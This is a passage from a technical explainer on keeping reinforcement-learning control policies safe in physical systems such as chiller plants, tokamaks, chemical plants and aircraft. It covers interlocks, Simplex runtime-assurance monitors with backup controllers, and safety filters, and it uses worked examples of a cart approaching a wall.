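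### Why the limits hold only approximately

An algorithm has to estimate the expected cost J_C from a limited number of episodes. In Safety Gym, one update for the simpler robots used 30. If one episode in 100 has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero, there is a 74% chance that a batch of 30 contains no costly episode. The estimate is then zero, and λ falls. If the batch contains one, the estimate is 3.3, which is above the budget of 2, and λ rises even though the true mean is only 1. Larger batches reduce this error but slow training. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy, or training may stop before finding it.

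More training can't remove the policy's dependence on the conditions in the simulator. Suppose the cart crashes whenever there is oil on the floor, each crash has a cost of 100, and oil appears in one training run in 1,000. The expected cost is 0.1, well below a budget of 2, so λ stays at zero and training doesn't penalise the crashes. If a leaking machine later puts oil on the floor in one run in ten, the expected cost rises to 10, five times the budget. The policy still commands the same actions, because λ is adjusted only during training.

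*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested this kind of shift with eight algorithms that controlled blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients. Policies that had met their constraints in training often broke them on new patients. After training, using a learned model of the patient to check each action and filter out unsafe ones increased the time in the target range by 13–14% for the Lagrangian version of PPO and for CPO.

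## How do learned policies and conventional controllers share the work?

Training keeps a policy only approximately within its limits, so engineers rarely let it control a machine alone. They keep most of the conventional control system and use the policy for one part of the job. The harm a bad output can do depends on which part the policy handles.

| Arrangement | What the policy produces | What commands the actuators | The worst the policy can do |
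|---|---|---|---|
| Target-setting | Targets or gains for conventional loops | The conventional loops | Choose the most harmful permitted target, which the loops then follow |
| Residual | A correction to a conventional controller's action | The sum of the two | Push the wrong way by the full permitted amount for as long as it runs |
| Interlocked | The actuator commands | The policy, until an interlock trips | Anything the actuators can do before the trip takes effect |
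| Offline | A plan that people check | The conventional system, following the plan | Produce a flawed plan that passes the checks |

### Setting targets and gains

Suppose the cart's policy chooses a target speed once a second, and a conventional loop sets the acceleration ten times a second:

u = K·(v_target − v)

The loop limits u to 5 m/s² in either direction, and the gain K determines how strongly it reacts to an error. If the designer allows only targets between 0 and 10 m/s, the cart never goes much faster than 10 m/s, whatever the network outputs. But the network can still set a target of 10 m/s when the cart is 8 metres from the wall, and the loop will follow it.

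A policy can also choose the gain. While the target stays constant, each step multiplies the speed error by 1 − 0.1·K. With K = 5, the error halves at each step. With K = 25, the error changes sign and grows by half at each step, until the cart alternates between full acceleration and full braking. A designer can prevent this by allowing only gains from 1 to 10. In systems with more state variables, limiting the range may not be enough, because switching rapidly between gains can make the system unstable even if it is stable under each one.

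### Cooling two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested target-setting on two real chiller plants, which produce cold water to cool large buildings (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Every five minutes, their system took 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which equipment to run. The plant's own control loops worked towards these targets. The building management system checked each action and could change it before passing it on.

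The learned part predicted the results of possible actions and searched for the best one:

1. Generate up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy every constraint on actions.
2. Use several neural networks to predict each candidate's energy use and its effect on the measurements that have limits.
3. Discard a candidate if the average prediction for any of these measurements, plus a multiple of the networks' disagreement, breaks a limit.
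4. Usually choose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for disagreement, and occasionally try another to gather data.

The system always satisfied the 59 constraints on actions, because checking them required no prediction. Satisfying the 24 constraints on measurements depended on correct predictions from the networks, and the system did so most of the time, at a rate comparable to Trane's conventional controller. Sometimes the constraints left no permitted action, and the team had to work out with Trane which ones to relax.

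Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, because this decision didn't suit the learned method. To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so switching one off committed the plant to that choice for much longer than the 15 minutes covered by the networks' predictions.

In three-month trials, the learned system and Trane's controller ran on alternate days. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, the team reported energy savings of about 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane's controller had been retuned beforehand, which makes the comparison more convincing. Savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment ran close to its maximum and the learned system had fewer choices.

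These trials did not establish lasting, large-scale use of the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own, which also searches over predictions, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as RL.

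### Three levels at a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma in magnetic fields. DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, runs in pulses called shots, each lasting several seconds. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe PACMAN, a framework for running learned controllers on it. The control software has three levels:

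- **Level 3** works out how to reach the experimenters' goals and requests, for example, a total heating power. PACMAN and its learned controllers run here.
- **Level 2** turns requests into commands for particular equipment, such as when to switch each heating beam on and off. It can reject a request that exceeds its configured limits.
- **Level 1** calculates the hardware commands, such as the voltage of a power supply.

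The levels resemble the division of work in the control room, where experimenters ask physics operators for a certain plasma, the operators can refuse, and engineers look after the equipment. Some older DIII-D algorithms span more than one level.

PACMAN itself also checks whether measurements are plausible and recent, for example by rejecting temperatures below zero. If a measurement that a model requires is missing, the model does not run in that cycle, and the controller that depends on it sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators. It then clamps every remaining command between a minimum and a maximum. The controller that suppresses waves in the plasma also has a limit on how fast it may change the beam power.

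These checks don't catch a measurement that is plausible but wrong. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues warn that sending no command is sometimes more dangerous than sending a bad one, and suggest that future versions could start a planned shutdown instead.

In PACMAN's RL experiment, neural networks calculated the power for the microwave heating, the beams aimed at the plasma's centre and the beams aimed off-centre. The aims were to follow a target for the plasma's pressure relative to the magnetic field and to create internal transport barriers, which are layers where heat escapes more slowly. Every 50 milliseconds, one network assessed the plasma and selected one of three others to calculate the heating powers. The calculation took 0.8 milliseconds. The published traces show the networks controlling a real shot within the hard-coded limits. The paper gives no measure of how closely the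 plasma followed its targets and refers to a separate publication by Wakatsuki for the results.

The framework has since appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*. Its typical cycle takes about 20 milliseconds, according to *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026).

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained a policy on about 18,000 past shots to control how fast the plasma rotates at different distances from its centre. In a real shot on DIII-D, the policy responded to changes in the target but left a persistent offset. The researchers attribute the offset to training the policy on smooth measurements processed after each shot, then running it on noisier live estimates. The policy received the present error but not the accumulated error, which a PID controller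 can use to remove a steady offset.

In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, Rothstein, Seo and colleagues used RL to avoid tearing modes, instabilities that can end a shot. Their policy kept the predicted instability below a threshold of 0.5 and used less beam power than a comparison shot. Magnetic measurements also showed no tearing mode, which matters because the prediction came from a learned model and would be weak evidence on its own.

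A controller's accuracy can also vary with plasma pressure. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), one series of RL controllers kept errors in the plasma's shape and centre below 2 centimetres at low pressure, but the errors grew as pressure rose. A later series did not have this problem in the conditions tested.

### Adding a limited correction

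In residual reinforcement learning, the conventional controller keeps running and the policy adds to its output:

u = u_conventional + u_learned

The learned policy starts from a working controller, so it needs less exploration. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) improved both hand-designed controllers and model predictive control this way in six simulated robot tasks. The combination succeeded in some long tasks where reinforcement learning alone failed.

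The formula does not limit the policy's correction. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) explains that a well-designed conventional controller can make the error shrink exponentially in the part of the system it controls, but this result ignores the learned correction. Designers who want a guarantee for the whole system need to limit that correction.

Suppose the cart's policy may add at most 1 m/s² in either direction, and the correction may change by at most 0.2 m/s² per step. A fault makes the policy request the full correction towards the wall for a while, after which it requests zero again. If the conventional controller does not react, the cart ends up too fast by:

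| Duration of the fault | Size limit only | Size and rate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.10 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.30 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 2 s | 2.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s |

The rate limit reduces the effect of a brief glitch by up to 80%. If the fault lasts half a second or more, the limit makes no difference to the final speed, because it slows the correction's return to zero as much as it slowed the rise.

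For a longer fault, the size limit and the conventional controller's margin matter more. Suppose the conventional controller starts full braking at 10 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, which is the last point at which it could stop the cart without the policy interfering. If the policy pushes towards the wall throughout, the cart slows at only 4 m/s² and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. With the rate limit, it still hits at 4.0 m/s.

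The designer can prevent this by making the cart start braking at 12.5 metres, the distance needed against an adversary with the same push, plus a small allowance for the time between decisions. The cart then stops in time whatever the network has learned, as long as the brakes work as assumed, but it brakes early even when the policy is right.

A conventional controller that pulls the machine back towards a target can also limit the effect of a constant wrong correction from the learned policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) used a proportional controller to bring a gripper to its goal. The controller's command was −k·(x − x*), where x is the gripper's position and x* the goal, and k was 0.3 in one direction. If each command moves the gripper by exactly the commanded distance, a constant wrong correction r shifts its resting point by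 r/k. A correction of 1.5 millimetres per step therefore leaves the gripper resting 5 millimetres from its goal instead of drifting further away. An integral term would remove this offset, but it would also cancel a helpful constant correction.

### Permitted actions held for too long

Without a controller that pulls the machine back, limits on a policy's actions don't limit the machine's state. Suppose the cart's policy has direct control and may accelerate the cart towards the wall at no more than 0.5 m/s², a tenth of the deceleration the brakes can produce. The cart starts at rest 100 metres from the wall, and the policy holds this maximum acceleration. The brakes could still stop the cart in time during the first 19 seconds, but after 20 seconds it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

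No command exceeded the limit, and the command stayed constant after the start, so a rate limit would have had nothing to restrict. Reducing the maximum acceleration to 0.05 m/s² only delays the crash to about 63 seconds and lowers the impact speed to 3.2 m/s. Similarly, a valve open slightly too far can eventually overfill a tank, even if its position is always within the permitted range.

Luo and colleagues also had both kinds of constraint. They could check 59 by looking at the action, but 24 depended on what the plant did next. For the cart, a useful limit has to depend on its distance and speed. A safety filter applies such a limit by correcting actions one at a time. Another option is to leave the actions unchanged and stop the process when the state becomes dangerous.

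### Direct control at two plants

At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an RL policy supplied by the automation company Yokogawa directly controls two valves on a distillation column. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators had adjusted these valves by hand because attempts to automate them with the plant's conventional control system had not succeeded.

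The companies introduced the policy in stages. It first trained on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its proposed valve settings by hand, so they could reject bad ones. In January and February 2022, it controlled the valves itself for 35 days. Operators phoned a manager several times during this period to ask whether they could switch it off, because it used the valves in ways they had not thought of. An improved version started in April 2022 and later became part of routine operation.

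The existing control system remained available throughout, and the plant kept its safety instrumentation. Staff say they can stop the policy and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. Operators used to control these valves manually, so this fallback works only if they keep that skill.

In a customer case study, Yokogawa credits the policy with a 40% reduction in steam use, a figure that comes from the companies themselves. A member of the plant's staff rates the policy's reliability at 100%. But by the rule of three, even a full year without a failure would show only that failures happen less often than about once every four months.

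Yokogawa (2025) later announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several RL policies directly control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the policies on a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to its conventional control system, CENTUM VP, to use the plant's existing safety functions. The announcement does not describe those functions or specify which faults would trigger them.

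The companies reported 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acidic gases, and about 5% less electricity. These were early results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Even if the results hold up, they measure efficiency and provide little evidence about rare faults.

### Why the shutdown system stays separate

An interlock limits the policy only if it trips early enough. Suppose a light barrier 12 metres from the wall triggers the cart's brakes after a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the cart passes the barrier at 10 m/s while accelerating fully, it is 5 centimetres too close to the wall to stop in time when the brakes come on. Moving the barrier a metre farther from the wall would prevent this collision. But if the policy accelerates fully from rest 100 metres from the wall, the cart reaches the barrier at about 30 m/s and needs 88 metres to stop. The interlock must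 therefore measure speed as well as distance, or something else must cap the speed.

The interlock should also take these measurements with its own sensors. If it shares a distance sensor with the policy and that sensor reads 20 metres too long, the error makes the cart brake late and also keeps the interlock from tripping.

In the process industry, the standard for safety instrumented systems is IEC 61511 (its first part is IEC's *Functional safety*, 2017). These systems bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Plants normally separate them from the basic process control system, which runs the process day to day. According to the 61508 Association's guidance on combined systems (2017), separation reduces three kinds of failure. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a power cut, disables both systems. In a common-mode failure, both fail in the same way.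 A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design or specification, and both systems may contain the same mistake if they share software.

A small calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose the controller drives a tank to a dangerous pressure once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the tank bursts once in 1,000 years on average. If 5% of the controller's failures also disable the shutdown system, the yearly rate is

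0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006

or about once in 170 years. Making the shutdown hardware more reliable can't bring the rate below once in 200 years, because the shared failures remain.

A learned policy can make accidents more frequent even if it shares no parts with the shutdown system. Suppose it saves energy by running a tank closer to its pressure limit, and pressure then rises dangerously once a year instead of once in ten years. With the same shutdown system, there will be ten times as many accidents. Engineers who install a policy therefore need to check how often the shutdown system will have to act, as well as whether it still works.

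Kenexis, a safety consultancy, notes in a podcast on IEC 61511 that the standard allows the basic process control system to count as a protection layer, but asks how much credit it deserves. If a learned policy running inside that system causes the danger, the same system is a poor choice for protecting against it.

Shutting a system down also requires a safe state for it to stop in. Stopping a pump may be harmless, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, which is one reason to switch to a backup controller instead. In a tokamak, shutting down the plasma can itself cause an accident.

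### Planning offline

Operators end a tokamak shot by reducing the current in the plasma, a phase called the rampdown. The rampdown pushes the plasma towards several instabilities, and a disruption, or sudden loss of control, can damage the machine. In one type of experiment at the European tokamak JET, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to 50%. Most disruptions in that campaign happened during the final phase.

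In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) proposed using a policy to plan rampdowns before the shot. They trained one in simulation for SPARC, a tokamak not yet in operation, with eight adjustable safety limits as inputs. An operator could change a limit and get a new plan within seconds, without retraining the policy. People could then check the plan in a more accurate simulator before programming it into the machine.

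A fixed plan has the advantage that people can inspect it, but it can't react to surprises. When the team tested one in a different simulator, it exceeded one limit significantly towards the end. The policy running live in the same simulator largely avoided this because it could respond to the plasma's behaviour and correct errors.

In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues tried the offline arrangement on TCV, a real tokamak in Lausanne. They learned a model of the plasma from 311 past rampdowns and used RL to plan the current, heating power and plasma shape. People then programmed the plans into the control system by hand.

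The experiment took nine shots. After the first, the team traced poor control of the plasma's position to an old software fault, which they used two more shots to fix. The next plan ended in a disruption, although it had looked stable. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the wall made a vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. Wang and colleagues added such errors to the training simulations and planned again. A later shot had a similar gap error without the same loss of stability.

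The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Two of them started with 20% more current than the earlier ones, and TCV had no rampdown data at that current under otherwise similar settings. In one of these two, a heating beam failed and an unplanned instability appeared, but the plasma still shut down without a disruption. The team urges caution in interpreting the results because there were so few shots.

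The checks before each shot had missed both the software fault and the sensitivity to gap errors. An offline plan is only as good as the model and the people who check it. The cart's fastest run, for example, would pass every check in a simulator with perfect brakes, but the cart would hit the wall if the real brakes were 5% weaker. With those weaker brakes, a plan to stop a metre short would leave half a metre to spare, provided the brakes stayed on until the cart was stationary.

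Wang and colleagues found that the RL plans were fairly simple, and suggested that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. RL therefore deserves somewhat less credit for the plans, but their simplicity makes them easier for people to check.

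## How does a monitor with a backup controller work?

A monitor checks a machine, such as an aircraft, while it runs and hands control to a backup controller when the learned policy may no longer be safe. The backup is a simple, trusted controller. This kind of supervision is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

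The policy can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument depends only on the backup controller and the monitor.

### The switching rule

No backup can rescue a machine from every state. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the backup can. If the cart's backup brakes fully, this region is the cart's safe set, b ≥ 0. A gentler backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² would have a smaller region, because it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, whereas full braking needs 10 metres.

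The monitor has to hand over while the backup can still keep the machine safe after one more decision. At every step it does the following:

1. Read the state x and the action u that the policy proposes.
2. Predict the next state, f(x, u).
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable region, carry out u.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

If the machine starts in the recoverable region, it never leaves, whatever the network outputs. At each step, the monitor accepts the policy's action only after checking that the next state is in the region. If it rejects the action, the backup takes over and, by definition, keeps the machine in the region.

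For the cart, one step with acceleration u changes the margin to

b − 0.1·v − 0.02·v·u − 0.005·u − 0.001·u²

At d = 12 and v = 10, the margin b is 2 metres. If the policy proposes +2 m/s², the margin after the step will be 0.59 metres, so the monitor allows the action, as it would any acceleration up to about 4.7 m/s². At the next step, the cart is 10.99 metres from the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s, and the monitor accepts only braking of at least 2.1 m/s². If the policy proposes +2 m/s² again, the backup takes over and stops the cart 59 centimetres from the wall.

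If a monitor can't check each action before it takes effect, for example because the policy acts more often than the monitor does, it has to allow for the worst possible action. Full acceleration for 0.1 seconds would leave b = −0.05, so the monitor must switch to the backup controller immediately, even if the policy was about to brake. If the monitor checks only every τ seconds, full acceleration between checks can use up 2·v·τ + 5·τ² metres of margin. With two checks a second and the cart travelling at 10 m/s, the monitor has to switch when the cart is still 21.25 metres from the wall.

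The monitor also needs to tell whether a state is recoverable, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. The first is to check a formula worked out in advance, such as b ≥ 0. The second is to simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the machine safely reaches a condition it can remain in, such as a car standing still, a fixed-wing aircraft circling or a spacecraft coasting in a safe orbit. Simulation works for complex machines when nobody can find a formula, but it takes more computing during operation, and longer manoeuvres are harder to predict accurately.

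A monitor that instead simulates the policy, and hands over when it predicts a collision, may do so too late to prevent one. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) explains why. If the cart accelerates fully from 12 metres and 10 m/s, it reaches the wall in 0.97 seconds. A monitor that simulates half a second ahead predicts no collision at first, and by the time it does, the brakes can no longer stop the cart.

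### How much of the policy's work is lost?

The backup is usually worse at the machine's job, so each early switch loses some of the benefit of the learned policy. Early switches can happen even when the monitor's predictions are perfect. For example, if a car's backup can only brake, the monitor has to switch to it while the car can still stop, even though the policy might have steered round the obstacle.

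Miller and colleagues used RL to learn when to switch. Their switching network chose between an untrusted controller and a backup, and earned a point for each step in which the untrusted controller was in charge. An unsafe state cost it

r_max/(γⁿ·(1 − γ))

where r_max is the largest reward for one step and n is the number of possible states. They proved that with this penalty, the highest-scoring switching rule is safe, provided that a safe rule exists. But with γ = 0.995 and a million states, the penalty would be a number with more than 2,000 digits. In the experiments, they replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run. For a run of 400 steps, this gives a penalty of about 1,500 points.

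The table compares the network with a method that calculates every state the machine could reach under the untrusted controller. It shows how much of the time the untrusted controller was in charge, averaged over 100 simulated runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Learned switching | Reachability method |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader on curved paths | 56.6% | 7.4% |
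| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method broke a safety limit in these runs, but 100 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%. The proof covers the best possible switching rule, which training only approximates. The learned switch also puts a neural network into the part of the system that engineers most need to trust.

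Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoided a neural network for this reason. They simulated a six-rotor drone whose backup turns off the rotors and opens a parachute. Without a monitor, wind carried the drone out of its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights. Their learned switch weighs nine quantities, including the drone's speed, its distance from the boundary and the wind, and people can inspect the weights. It balanced the risk of leaving the airspace against needless parachute openings better than a rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary, which takes no account of whether the drone is flying towards the boundary.

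Training the switch was awkward because opening the parachute ends the mission. If the algorithm opens it at random in 1% of steps, only about one flight in 23,000 reaches 1,000 steps. Lazarus and colleagues therefore started training with flights that used the fixed-distance rule, then trained the switch further.

A monitor can also avoid early switching by using conditions that are derived mathematically instead of learned. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives such conditions for a neural network that controls a simulated local power grid. In its experiments, the monitor handed over control only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. The amount of unnecessary early switching therefore depends heavily on how accurately designers can calculate the recoverable region.

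### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex approach, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the backup controller stays in control once it has taken over. This is safe but usually means abandoning the task. More recent designs return control to the policy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, describes a design that does so when the system is both safe and stable.

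If the monitor returns control too readily, the machine can jerk back and forth. Suppose the cart is 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and its policy always proposes full acceleration. The monitor brakes for one step, lowering the speed to 9.5 m/s. Full acceleration would now leave a margin of 5 centimetres, so the monitor allows it for one step, then brakes for the rest of the way. The cart has gone from full braking to full acceleration and back within 0.3 seconds. It never leaves the safe set, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

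Designers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, but the backup must be able to meet it. Full braking doesn't change b, so a monitor that waits for a margin of 5 metres would leave the cart standing 2 metres from the wall until someone intervened. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the policy for a number of steps and return control only if the monitor wouldn't have to intervene again in that time. For one of their test systems, they use a simpler rule based on the distance from the switching boundary.

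Their Neural Simplex architecture also retrains the policy while the backup is in charge:

1. The policy keeps proposing actions, but the machine doesn't carry them out.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each proposal one step ahead.
3. A proposal that would leave the recoverable region earns a large penalty. Any other proposal earns the usual reward for performance.
4. The learning algorithm uses these results to update the policy.

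Phan and colleagues tested such penalties on a simulated pendulum. They trained policies with two RL algorithms for a million steps each, then ran them from 1,000 random starting states. Policies penalised for unsafe proposals during training never proposed an unrecoverable action in these runs. Policies that had instead learned from the backup's actions, which replaced their unsafe proposals during training, proposed one in every run. This agrees with the CBF-RL result, where a policy trained with a filter but no penalty performed badly once the filter was removed.

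The monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds after engineers retrain the policy. Hobbs and colleagues list this as a practical advantage of runtime assurance, since engineers can update the complicated part of the software without verifying the safety mechanism again.

### Checking the plan instead of the backup

A backup that is provably safe in every situation may be hard to build. Braking works for a cart on an empty track, but a group of aircraft on crossing paths needs a manoeuvre that depends on where everyone is. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to trust the backup in advance. Their monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it:

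1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The backup writes a plan that starts with this action and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if the machine stays safe during the plan and forever afterwards.
4. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it in place of the old one.
5. The machine carries out the next action in the stored plan.

In the cart example, the first plan is one step at +2 m/s² followed by full braking. The monitor accepts it, and the cart accelerates. If the policy proposes +2 m/s² again, the new plan ends in a crash, so the monitor rejects it and the cart continues with the stored plan, whose next action is full braking. The machine also continues with the stored plan if a check takes too long. As long as the machine starts with a safe plan and the simulation is correct, it always has one, even if both the policy and the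 backup controller fail.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The main controller ignored the other aircraft. The backup was a set of neural networks that compress the tables used by ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu's designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (about 457 metres) apart.

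| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced much larger detours than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The half-foot margin in the last row is enough only because the monitor predicted the aircraft's motion with the same model that simulated it. For seven simulated ground robots, Mehmood and colleagues also calculated every position that sensor errors or disturbances could lead to, which took about 2 milliseconds. They consider this kind of calculation currently intractable for large nonlinear systems like the group of F-16s.

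Even the simpler check would be slow for 15 aircraft. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. Between decisions, the laptop could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for each of the 15 aircraft, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. With too little computing power, the aircraft would spend much of their time following old plans.

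### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16s since 2014, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre immediately, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and performs its single backup manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.

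Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed "two recover" three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked doing no harm first among the system's requirements, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. It also does nothing if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

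The designers took early switching just as seriously. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery is still possible. An alert pilot would have pulled up before that limit, so a later takeover doesn't count as a nuisance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

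No single manoeuvre suits every danger, so one automatic system for avoiding other aircraft chooses between nine manoeuvres. Some designs intervene only when a single safe manoeuvre is left. Separate monitors can also call for conflicting manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues note that if an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up and cross the boundary. A combined system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

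On the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for research, humans back up the software instead. Learned policies have flown the plane in mock dogfights, with safety pilots on board who could switch the policies off. Human backups can judge situations that no designer foresaw, but they have to notice the danger in time, and the 2016 flight shows how little time they may have.

### What the monitor has to get right

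Simplex still relies on the monitor and backup being correct, and an error in the monitor can prevent both controllers from keeping the system safe. On an oiled floor, for example, the cart's monitor still accepts +2 m/s² at 12 metres because its formula assumes the floor is dry. The advantage is that, unlike most large networks, a monitor and a simple backup are small enough to analyse in full.

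Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, did this at NASA with a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that a Simplex system stays safe if three conditions hold:

- At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's test is satisfied or the backup can handle the state.
- From any safe state, the untrusted controller can't cause a violation before the next check, and at that check the monitor's test is still satisfied or the backup can handle the state.
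- From any state the backup can handle, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Another rule covers returning control to the untrusted controller. The proof treats that controller as a black box, but engineers have to show that the conditions hold for their own aircraft, usually by assuming a maximum speed and a maximum time between checks. In one of NASA's examples, an aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The untrusted controller flies it in the inner part, and the backup turns it back towards the centre when it enters the surrounding ring. The ring has to be as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between checks plus twice its turning radius. At 50 m/s, with one check a second and a turning radius of 200 metres, the ring has to be 450 metres wide.

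In another example, one drone follows another and must stay more than D metres behind. Let ΔV be the largest possible speed difference, A the backup's braking power and τ the time between checks. In the worst case, the follower closes in at ΔV until the next check and then brakes, so the monitor must hand over when the gap falls to

D + ΔV·τ + ΔV²/(2·A)

With a speed difference of 10 m/s, braking of 5 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the minimum gap is D + 11 metres. The condition printed in the paper gives D + 9.975 metres, and it allows smaller gaps when checks are rarer, which can't be right. This is probably a misprint, because a proof checker should have rejected it. But a programmer who copied the printed formula into a drone would build an unsafe monitor, despite a correct proof.

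ASTM International's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it puts most of the verification burden on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, so that developers can use a complex controller that they could not verify under existing standards. It also allows several backups, each for a different danger. The second version, from 2021, allows designs that correct an action instead of switching controllers. NASA published its own preliminary recommendations in 2023.

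Permission to fly comes from authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, not from either document. Hobbs and colleagues call Simplex a near-term path to certification, but in commercial aviation, developers must show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure expected more than once in a billion flight hours.

The more often the monitor and backup have to act, the more reliable they must be. Of the two policies with the same average error rate, one makes a dangerous error every 28,000 hours and the other every 56 hours. If each dangerous error would destroy the aircraft without intervention, then keeping losses below one per billion hours means the monitor and backup can fail only once in about 36,000 interventions with the first policy, and once in about 18 million with the second. Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability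 of Auto GCAS as 98%, which is valuable as a backup for a trained pilot who rarely needs it, but would not be enough for either of these policies. Hobbs and colleagues also stress that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller.

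## How does a safety filter correct an unsafe action?

A safety filter checks every action the policy proposes and replaces any unsafe one, usually with the nearest safe action. In a Simplex system, by contrast, the backup controller replaces the policy completely, even when a small correction would be enough. When the cart was 10.99 metres from the wall, for example, the backup braked at 5 m/s², although 2.1 m/s² would have been enough for that step.

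### The nearest safe action

At every step, the filter solves the same problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to f(x, u) being in the safe set

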